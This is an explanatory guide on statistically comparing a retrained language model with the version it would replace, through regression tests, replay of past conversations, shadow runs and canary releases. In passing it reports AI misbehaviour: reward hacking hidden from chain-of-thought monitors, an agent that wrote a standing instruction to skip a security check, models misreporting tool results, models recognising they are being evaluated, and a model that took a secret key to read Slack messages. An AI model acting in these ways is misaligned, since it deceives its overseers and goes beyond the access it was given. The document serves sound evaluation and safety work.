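| Data checks | Very low, apart from human reading | Copies, personal details, open harm, leaked test items | Misses tendencies spread across many examples |
| Forecast by a language model | Low, but the best version needs results from earlier fine-tunes | Known failures that the data encourage | Many false alarms |
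| Persona vectors | About one to two and a half minutes per 1,000 examples on a small model | Shifts in a named trait | Less reliable when the data are far from the trait in subject |
| Data attribution | From one pass of training upwards | Examples that affect a chosen test | Loses accuracy as the weights move |
| Pilot run | A fraction of the training, plus full testing | Any common effect that the tests cover | Misses rare examples and effects that need more data or another model |
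| Certified bound | Nearly three times ordinary training in a small test | Nothing to detect, since it prevents a loss of accuracy | Too loose for whole language models |

For its first fine-tune, the support company could check the data and have a language model report on the whole set. Before training the candidate, it should write down the predicted side effects and add a test for each one. After a few fine-tunes, it can compare those predictions with the results and decide how much to rely on future predictions.

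## Comparing the retrained model with the one it would replace

Once the support company has trained its candidate, it can give the candidate and the current model the same prompts and count each model's errors. But a test the company can afford may be too small to detect a decline that matters, and one that developers have used too often can show a gain that isn't real.

### Building the tests

Regression tests should draw on past failures. If an assistant once gave a customer somebody else's address, every later version should be tested on that conversation. Pandey (2026), in *Your ML model passed every test*, recommends keeping a collection of a few hundred awkward examples, written by people who know where the system breaks, and adding new test cases after every incident. Each incident should be tested in several variants, with different names, products and wording, because a model can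 learn to handle one conversation without learning the general rule.

Regression tests cover only problems that somebody has already noticed. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a proposal for judging deployed language models, therefore pairs a permanent regression set with a fresh set that reflects changes in use. The support company can write fresh prompts about products and policies newer than its training data before it replays real conversations in bulk.

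The tests also need enough prompts from each group of users and each rare but important use. Pandey warns that a model with 94% accuracy overall may be only 61% accurate for the customers who bring in most of the revenue. For the same reason, Abbas and colleagues want limits on failures to hold within each affected group. If 1% of customers write in Portuguese, a random sample of 2,000 prompts contains about 20 of theirs, and even if the model passes all 20, its true failure rate on such prompts could still be 14%. The company should test perhaps 300 prompts from each such group, then weight the groups by their share of real traffic in the overall result.

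Both models have to run with the same tools, documents, filters and numerical precision as in the live service. The *Safin-1.5* team, for example, trains a full model, removes the parts that hold hazardous knowledge before release, and runs its acceptance tests on the model without those parts. Surrounding text matters too, since *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that adding irrelevant context to a prompt flips individual predictions even where overall accuracy does not show it. A question asked alone may therefore get a different answer when it follows three pages of returns policy.

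If the candidate comes with a new system prompt, the main comparison is between the current model with the old prompt and the candidate with the new one. Also running the candidate with the old prompt helps to show whether the training or the prompt caused a difference.

Some products also depend on how confident a model is. The support assistant might hand a case to staff whenever its confidence is below 70%. Fine-tuning could make it more confident without making it more accurate, so it would hand over fewer cases and give customers more wrong answers. Pandey recommends checking that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and notes that fine-tuning often disrupts this match between confidence and accuracy.

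### What an average hides

The company runs both models on 2,000 prompts. The current model fails 40 and the candidate fails 44, so the failure rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. The results for individual prompts look less stable:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Current model passes** | 1,930 | 30 |
| **Current model fails** | 26 | 14 |

A *flip* is a test item that one of the two models gets right and the other gets wrong. Here there are 56 flips, 14 times the net change of four. The 30 items that the current model gets right and the candidate gets wrong are *negative flips*. Researchers usually divide these by the number of items the current model gets right, which gives a negative flip rate of 30/1,960, or 1.5%.

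Customers notice negative flips more than averages, because they rely on what already works. The flips may also share a cause. If 100 of the 2,000 prompts are in Spanish and eight of the 30 negative flips are among them, failures in Spanish could rise from two to ten while the overall rate barely moves. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of openly available models and reports that Llama 3.1 gained in three subjects but lost in physics, while Qwen 3 gained in three but lost in law. Someone who upgraded to Llama 3.1 for its better average and used it for physics would have been worse off.

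No signal predicts in every case which items an update will break, according to the title of *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), so the company has to run both models and examine where their outputs differ. *Beyond the Mean* cites an adapter that cut negative flips by up to 40%, so a team that finds too many could try an adapter instead of abandoning the candidate.

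Pass or fail isn't the only result that can change. Abbas and colleagues measure drift between version t and version t+1 as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where x is a request drawn from real use and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t chooses, such as answering, declining, handing over to staff or authorising an action. If the current assistant hands over 500 of the 2,000 prompts and the candidate hands over 400, the net change is five percentage points. But the candidate may have reached 400 by answering 160 prompts that used to go to staff and handing over 60 that it used to answer. Then D = 220/2,000, or 11%. The 160 are what the company wanted, provided the answers are right. Nobody asked for the other 60.

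Abbas and colleagues stress that a high D does not in itself mean the candidate has failed. A low D is not enough to pass it either. If the current model tells customers they have 30 days to return a kettle and the candidate tells them 14, both have "answered" and D is zero. D is useful as an easy way to find requests that a person should read, alongside tests of whether the answers are correct.

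### How much worse the candidate could be

The candidate failed four more prompts than the current model, which could easily be luck. The usual test for paired results, *McNemar's test*, ignores the 1,944 prompts on which the models agree and checks whether the 56 flips favor one model by more than chance would explain. If the two models were equally good, each flip would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is (30 − 26)²/(30 + 26) = 0.29, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. By exact calculation, two equally good models would split 56 flips at least as unevenly as 30 to 26 about 69% of the time.

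The test therefore finds no significant difference. This only means that it didn't find strong evidence of a change, though people often read it as "nothing got worse". A weak test will rarely find such evidence even when the model has got worse. With 100 prompts, a candidate could break five and fix one, raising failures from 2% to 6%, and the exact test would still find no significant difference (a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time). Requiring a team only to show "no significant difference" would therefore give it an incentive to test as little as possible.

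A *non-inferiority test* puts the burden of proof on the candidate. The company first fixes a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest worsening that it will accept. It then works out how bad the true change could plausibly be, and passes the candidate only if even that is within the margin. With b newly broken items, c newly fixed items and n prompts, the calculation is:

- Estimated worsening: (b − c)/n = 4/2,000 = 0.20 percentage points.
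- Standard error, which measures the uncertainty from having only a sample of prompts: √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √55.99/2,000 = 0.37 points.
- One-sided 95% upper limit: 0.20 + 1.645 × 0.37 = about 0.8 points.

The retrained model passes if the margin is 1 percentage point and fails if it is 0.5. Because the same results could justify either decision, whoever is responsible for the margin has to set it before anyone sees them. It helps to convert the margin into a number of failures. For an assistant that handles 100,000 conversations a month, a margin of 1 percentage point allows up to 1,000 more failures a month than the current model produces.

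Running both models on the same prompts makes the test more precise without requiring more runs. If the company had used a separate set of 2,000 prompts for each model and got the same failure rates, the upper limit would have been about 0.95 points.

A candidate that fails the stricter margin may not be 0.5 points worse than the current model. With 2,000 prompts and this many flips, even a candidate with the same true failure rate as the current model would fail that margin about 62% of the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take roughly 6,900 prompts. A company that sets a tight margin without running a large enough test will reject many harmless candidates and be tempted to loosen the margin.

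Counting failures also treats them all as equally serious. One leaked home address among the 30 newly broken items matters more than 26 repaired greetings. Abbas and colleagues leave harms that can't sensibly be priced out of the overall score and set a separate limit for each. The company could make any leak of customer data a *blocking criterion*, a result that stops the release regardless of the other figures.

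### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

If neither model leaks an address in 2,000 prompts, the company still knows fairly little about how often either one will. When a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Zero failures in 2,000 trials therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.15%. At 100,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.15% would mean 150 leaks a month.

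To lower the limit to 0.003%, or three leaks a month, the company needs about 100,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need around 158,000 trials.

Comparing two models on a rare failure takes even more prompts. If the current model leaks an address once in 10,000 conversations and the candidate does so twice in 10,000, a test needs about 190,000 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. These figures assume that each prompt is drawn independently from real use. Rewording 100 conversations 1,000 times each doesn't produce 100,000 independent trials, because the model may respond the same way to every version of a conversation.

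The company can get more from a limited budget by concentrating its tests on situations in which the failure is likely. It will learn more about leaks from 2,000 conversations in which someone pretends to be another customer than from 100,000 questions about delivery times. It can't use these tests to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use unless it also knows how common such pretence is, but it can compare the two models directly. Average rates matter less for deliberate attacks, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can use it repeatedly.

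### Random variation, grading errors and false alarms

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can pass a test item on one run and fail it on the next. If a model passes an item 90% of the time, two runs will give different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The company should therefore first run the current model on the 2,000 prompts twice and count the flips. If there are 50, the 56 flips between the current model and the candidate are unremarkable.

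Making the models always choose the most probable word removes the visible randomness, but comparing their single answers can still misjudge which items changed. *Beyond the Mean* checked such comparisons against estimates of how likely each version was to answer each question correctly. The comparisons missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 95% to 60%, the loss is serious, but the most probable answer may still be correct, so the comparison can miss it.

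Repeated runs solve this but take more computation. They are most useful for finding out which prompts' results have changed. For estimating the average change, new prompts usually add more information than repeats of old ones, so it is sensible to run every prompt once and rerun only the most important ones and those whose results differed between the two models. Evaluators have to average the runs for each prompt before calculating the standard error, otherwise ten runs of 200 prompts will look as informative as 2,000 prompts.

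Automated graders add their own errors. If a grader misses 10% of real failures and wrongly fails 3% of good answers, it will report a failure rate of 4.7% when the true rate is 2%, and most of the failures it reports will be false. If the true rate then rises by 1 percentage point, the reported rate will rise by 0.87 points. The company can allow for this kind of error because it affects both models equally.

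Grading errors that affect the two models differently are more dangerous. The support company trained its candidate to give shorter answers. If the grader tends to mark down short answers, and so wrongly fails one more answer in every hundred from the candidate, the candidate will look 1 point worse than it is and the company could reject a good release. A grader that favors short, confident answers could hide a real 1-point loss. People should therefore grade a random sample of both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the company should estimate the grader's errors for each model separately. People should also read all 56 flips, which would take an afternoon.

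Running many tests creates false alarms. If a company checks 20 independent measures at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Eight flips in the same direction, as with the newly broken Spanish prompts, would happen by chance only 0.8% of the time. But a company that looked through 20 groups of customers would have up to a 15% chance of finding a result that extreme in at least one of them. The common *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, here to 0.25%, so the Spanish result would no longer be significant.

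If a loss on Spanish prompts is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups compared, that is a poor reason to ignore it, because the correction reduces false alarms by making real losses harder to detect. A better response is to test both models on several hundred new Spanish prompts. If the loss appears again, the second result needs no such correction, because the company chose the group before it saw the new data.

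Non-inferiority tests have the reverse problem. If a candidate must pass all of them, adding more makes a good candidate more likely to fail, though it does not make it easier for a bad one to pass. A good candidate with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 12% chance of passing them all. The company should block release on only a few criteria, test those on large samples, and use the other measures to decide what to investigate.

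### Small losses over many releases

Each margin allows some loss in performance, and these losses can add up over successive releases. If the support company compares each candidate only with the version before it and allows the failure rate to rise by 0.5 percentage points each time, the rate could go from 2% to 7% over ten releases without any candidate failing the check.

A model's average score can rise with every release while its score in one category declines. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) analyses this problem for systems that repeatedly revise themselves. Suppose an assistant scores 95% on refunds and 60% on tracking parcels, and a rule accepts any change that raises the average and lowers neither score by more than two points. A change that lowers the refunds score by two points and raises the tracking score by three would pass. After ten such changes, tracking is at 90% and refunds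 are at 75%, although every release has improved the average.

The remedy is to also compare each category with a fixed earlier version, as in FDA's plans for medical devices. The second of those changes would then fail, because it would be four points below the original 95%. Hamm and Zhang proved that, under this rule, no category can fall below its starting level by more than the tolerance plus twice the measurement error, however many changes the company accepts. Comparing each category with its best score so far protects later gains in the same way. However, stricter comparisons let fewer changes through, and a score that was high by chance can be hard for later versions to match.

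They also tested the rules by having a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt for reasoning tasks. Without such a baseline for each category, a prompt that had lost a category was put into use at some point in 13 of 30 runs. A team that examined only the final prompt would have missed all of these losses. With either kind of baseline, none of 30 runs lost a category. The experiments changed prompts rather than weights, but the proof doesn't depend on how a change is made.

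The fixed baseline depends on accurate measurement. For a single decision covering ten categories and two models, with 1,000 prompts per category, Hamm and Zhang's formula gives an error of up to 5.8 points in each score, at 95% confidence. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 33,000 prompts per category. The formula makes very few assumptions, so the typical error is smaller. Even so, for a company with a few hundred prompts per category, the fixed baseline is sensible protection but not a guarantee.

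*Safin-1.5* requires a retrained model to resist attacks better than the current model. The retrained model must also stay within a set tolerance of the original model, which serves as a fixed baseline, on answering harmless requests and following instructions.

Resistance to attacks has no such fixed baseline. Once the current model resists the original attacks well, the team measures improvement on a harder set and allows the original attacks to succeed slightly more often than they do against the current model. Those small increases could add up over many rounds. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0.25% for the previous generation, Safin-1, to 1.25% for Safin-1.5. If the team used HarmBench's 400 text prompts, successes rose from one to five, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The two generations also differ in other ways.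 Comparing each release with the same fixed model would track small increases like this one.

The support company needs to keep a working copy of its fixed version, including the prompt and documents, not just the old scores. When the refund policy changes, the expected answers change too, so for a fair comparison the company has to run the old model on the revised tests with the new policy document. A company that rents its model should find out when the provider will withdraw the old version.

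### Tests spoiled by training and selection

The tests described so far work only if the candidate hasn't been shaped to pass them. Searching the training data for test items prevents outright copying, but choosing between versions by their test scores also gradually makes those scores less reliable. If a team saves 20 equally good versions during training, and chance moves each one's measured failure rate by about 0.3 points, the version with the best score will look more than half a point better than it is. Hamm and Zhang cite a method for automatically improving prompts in which accuracy on the examples used for selection was 5 to 20 points higher than on new ones.

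Regression tests become less informative especially quickly, because developers can see the test while they fix the failure. A pass then shows that the model handles that conversation, which is worth knowing, but is little evidence that it handles similar ones. This is another reason to write several variants of each incident and keep some of them hidden from the developers.

Hamm and Zhang's solution is to keep a separate set of test items and show developers only whether each candidate was accepted or rejected. Each result still reveals a little about the items, so the set needs replacing after a certain number of accepted changes. Developers whose candidate fails will also want to know why, which this result doesn't show. The support company could show them the failed items, then move those items to the regression set and write new hidden ones.

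A system can even learn unsafe behavior from its tests. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on an AI agent that revised both itself and how it improved itself. The researchers planted tasks in its benchmark that were easier to pass by skipping a security check on websites. The agent added a standing instruction to skip the check. Its successors then wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks outside the benchmark, and kept doing so after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

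Training can accidentally spoil a measurement, as a case at Google shows. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, or taking shortcuts that earn a good score without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related wording, fell by 61% over the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

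If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2). A team that compared the earlier and later versions by reading their reasoning would have reported a large improvement and released the worse version. The penalty probably caused this, because the wording stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning). Redwood says that after such training, developers might see bad behaviour and take it for an honest mistake because the reasoning looks innocent. If they start training the next model on this reasoning, that model may partly inherit the habit.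 Redwood also notes that Anthropic's safety claims did not rely much on the reasoning. The lesson for developers is to record which measurements influenced training, even by accident, and to base the comparison on others, such as an examination of the solutions, which in Google's case revealed what the reasoning no longer showed.

### Comparing the models' internal workings

*Model diffing* compares what happens inside the two models as they process the same text. It appeals to developers because a model's answers show only the behaviour that the test prompts trigger. For instance, GPT-4o trained partly on insecure code looked almost normal until it was prompted to answer in the form of a Python string.

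The simplest method subtracts the current model's activations from the candidate's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues gave models random text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the difference over the first few words. When they amplified that difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. An automated investigator given these differences was much better at working out what a model had been trained on than one that could only ask the model questions. The method worked on models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, including some trained to be misaligned and some that had picked up traits by subliminal learning.

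The traces may have been so clear because these fine-tunes were narrow. Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to their data. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning set largely removed the traces. A company that mixes in general text to limit forgetting could therefore make its model harder to inspect this way.

The *crosscoder*, a more detailed method that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, breaks both models' activity into one shared list of features. Each feature has a vector of length r describing its effect in the current model and a vector of length s describing its effect in the candidate. The ratio s/(r + s) is near 0.5 for a feature that both models use, near 1 for one that is new in the candidate, and near 0 for one that has disappeared. A reviewer can then read examples of text that activate the new features.

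Early crosscoders exaggerated the differences between models. In another 2025 study, Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that the usual training penalty for using many features at a time could make a shared feature look unique to the fine-tuned model. A different training method avoided most of these errors. A crosscoder trained this way compared a small Google model before and after chat training and found new features related to refusals, false information and personal questions, roughly what one would expect such training to add.

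OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment probably provides the strongest link between a diffing result and behaviour. Its researchers found a feature by comparing GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning, then changed the model's behaviour by adjusting that feature. Without an intervention like this, a new feature is only tentative evidence of a change in behaviour, because it may have no effect or its label may be wrong.

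Most companies that fine-tune through a provider can't use model diffing, just as they can't use persona vectors. There is also no accepted threshold for how much internal change is too much. A harmless change of tone might alter more features than a dangerous change in a rare situation. For now, model diffing is most useful for suggesting tests. If a diff of the support assistant found a new feature that responds to customers threatening legal action, the company could write 300 such conversations and give them to both models.

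## Replaying real use and releasing in stages

A company can write test prompts only for situations it thinks of, and its customers will bring others. To get closer to real use, it can run the new model on past conversations, then on live requests without showing customers its answers, and finally release it to a small share of customers. Only the last step shows how people react to the new model, but it also exposes them to the model's faults.

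### Deployment simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to replay past conversations, which it calls *deployment simulation*. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), it has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the old reply.
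2. Have the candidate write the next reply, with tools and settings as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Run an automated search of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix a grading prompt for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

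If the support company replayed 20,000 messages and the candidate promised an unauthorised refund in 12 of its replies, the company would forecast 60 such promises per 100,000 replies.

The replay covers only one reply per conversation. The support company trained its candidate to give shorter answers, but the earlier replies in each replayed conversation would still be the current model's long ones, so the company wouldn't learn whether short answers make customers ask more follow-up questions. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, though they measured misbehaviour, not how customers react to short answers.

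They tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were types of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. GPT-5 graded the replies.

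### How accurate the forecasts were

Whoever decides on a release will first want to know whether it will make a misbehaviour more or less common. OpenAI's older tests for disallowed content use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases that both methods covered and where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least 1.5 times after a release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 (92%) and the older tests in 7 (54%). Three of the older tests' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no unsafe answers from any of the models and so couldn't show a change. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large. When smaller changes are included, the gap on the comparable categories narrows, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

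Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 range from very good to very bad. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
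|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was far below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's and 21 times the forecast. An organisation relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear.

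Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and the tests they would apply. Their main hypothesis, that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2's rates, was not supported. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, which depends on how improbable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Without the last two rows of the table, its average would have been better. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. It is therefore better at predicting large changes than at confirming that little has changed.

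The simulation outperformed the older tests (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the older tests' estimates after seeing the results. The forecasts also weren't strictly made before release. The team filed a first set on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation and filed a second on April 20, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results.

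There is less evidence that the search for new misbehaviour works. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found it by running their automated search on a simulated GPT-5.1 release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the fault was fairly common.

### Errors from an imperfect copy of the live service

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently or because the simulation differs from the live service. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so any gap between the result and the actual rate had to come from the simulation. They then compared this result with that of simulating GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations. The two simulations differed only in what people had asked.

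The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect copy of the live service, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service's, which they have since corrected. Tool use is harder to reproduce because a web search returns different pages a month later, and a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Letting the candidate use live tools would be dangerous. If the support company replayed last month's refund requests with a working refund tool, it would pay those customers again.

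OpenAI instead has another language model generate the tools' responses. To make them realistic, OpenAI gives this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and results, and read-only access to network services. A judge model then compares the real and simulated versions of a task and tries to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of these aids, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the figure was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The experiment used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff.

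The choice of past conversations also matters. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that. Williams and colleagues now think it may be better to replay only the most recent conversations. For the support company, last month's messages would be a better sample than last year's, unless its Christmas season is about to start.

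Replay also can't find very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a company that replays fewer messages can measure only more common behaviour. If the support company replays 20,000 messages and finds no leaked addresses, the rule of three excludes only leak rates above 0.015%, so at its volume there could still be up to 15 leaks a month.

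### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers, and OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Traditional tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it identified 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests. The clues were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. The real conversations it labelled this way were typically ones in which users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Replay removes most of the clues because real people wrote the messages for their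 own purposes.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more generally, such as how somebody might grade or monitor it, in 62% and 76% of those tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates on all three measures.

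Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

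The gap between 34 and 73 is too large to be due to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. The judge model picked the simulated version as real 42.6% of the time, so it could sometimes tell the difference. The tools may be one trigger. According to a reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models start to reason about whether they are in a test when they encounter tool errors or other surprises, such as a file that someone has edited since the model last read it.

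OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model expressed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Excluding the other tasks helps only if a model's awareness shows up in its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which the monitor used to judge misbehaviour. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research thought Astra's awareness made Apollo's tests much less informative.

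### Private conversations and public substitutes

Replay requires a company to process what its users wrote. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, automatically removed identifying information first, and published only overall rates. It left out temporary chats, chats by its employees and by business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers' own software and from its coding tool Codex. The main results therefore omit much of the work for which people depend on these models most.

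The support company will also have to remove names and addresses, but if it simply deletes them, the test can't show whether a candidate model would leak them. Replacing each customer's details with invented ones, consistently throughout a conversation, protects the customer and keeps the test useful.

Outsiders without access to private conversations can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that people agreed to make public in return for free use of ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

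The dataset's main weakness is that its chats are old and short. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the sampled chats had no more than two user messages, and that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks than for the others. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average.

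Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models that Anthropic's testing tool Petri had also rated, the two methods agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge may favour OpenAI's own models. Switching to another judge barely changed the ranking, but OpenAI made that one too.

### Shadow runs

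A shadow run uses live requests, which are newer than those in a replay and pass through the actual servers, so it can reveal slow answers, crashes under load and missing documents. The support company would collect about 23,000 conversations in a week. The shadow run should last at least a week, because weekend customers may ask different questions.

A shadow run takes about as much computing as serving the customers a second time, unless the company copies only a sample of requests. Like a replay, it can't show how customers would respond to the candidate, and the company has to block or simulate any tool that changes something.

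Running software on live traffic without letting it act is especially useful when the software makes yes-or-no decisions, because staff can count its mistakes before they affect anyone. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses to reject requests outside what its customer-service agents are meant to do. The filter first runs on live traffic without blocking anything. If legitimate requests turn up that its list of permitted subjects doesn't properly cover, Uber adds them to the list.

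### A canary release with stopping rules

In a *canary release*, the company first gives the candidate to a small share of customers and watches for trouble before releasing it more widely. This can reveal effects that depend on people's reactions, such as complaints or abandoned conversations.

Suppose the support company gives its candidate to a random 10% of customers for two weeks. The company handles about 3,300 conversations a day, so the candidate gets about 330. It assigns customers rather than conversations, so that each customer keeps the same model throughout. It mainly measures how often customers complain about the answer, which happens in 5% of conversations with the current model.

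Checking the figures every day makes a false alarm more likely. If the company tested for an increase at the 5% level each day and stopped at the first significant result, it would reject a harmless candidate about one time in five. It should therefore fix the number of checks in advance and apply the Bonferroni correction, which for four checks means testing each at the 1.25% level.

If n conversations have gone to the candidate and m to the current model, the standard error of the difference between their complaint rates is

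√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/n + 1/m))

After one day, n is 330 and m is 2,970, so the standard error is 1.26 percentage points. Chance alone produces a difference of more than 2.24 standard errors in 1.25% of cases, so the first limit is 2.24 × 1.26, or 2.8 points. The other limits follow in the same way.

| Check after | Conversations with the candidate | Roll back if its complaint rate is higher by at least |
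|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 330 | 2.8 points |
| 3 days | 990 | 1.6 points |
| 7 days | 2,310 | 1.1 points |
| 14 days | 4,620 | 0.8 points |

If the candidate raises complaints from 5% to 7%, the first check has a 28% chance of detecting the increase. By the third day the chance is at least 67%, and by the seventh at least 95%. Stopping on the third day would limit the damage to about 20 extra complaints, compared with about 200 if every customer had received the candidate. Smaller increases are much harder to detect. If complaints rise by half a percentage point, the final check will detect it only 23% of the time.

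A candidate that completes the staged release without a rollback may still not be fit for full release, so the company also needs a rule for promotion, such as a non-inferiority margin of 1 point. If complaints are 0.2 points higher after 14 days, the upper limit of the plausible increase is 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.34, or about 0.8 points, and the candidate passes. If they are 0.6 points higher, the limit is about 1.2 points, and the result justifies neither promotion nor a rollback. The company should decide beforehand what to do in that case, because a team that has waited two weeks will be tempted to call it a pass. Keeping the current model is the safer default.

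Some events, such as one confirmed leak of a customer's address, should stop the release immediately rather than wait for a scheduled check. But a canary is a poor way to look for such failures. If the candidate leaks an address once in 10,000 conversations, there is only a 37% chance of seeing at least one leak in 4,620 conversations.

### A/B tests

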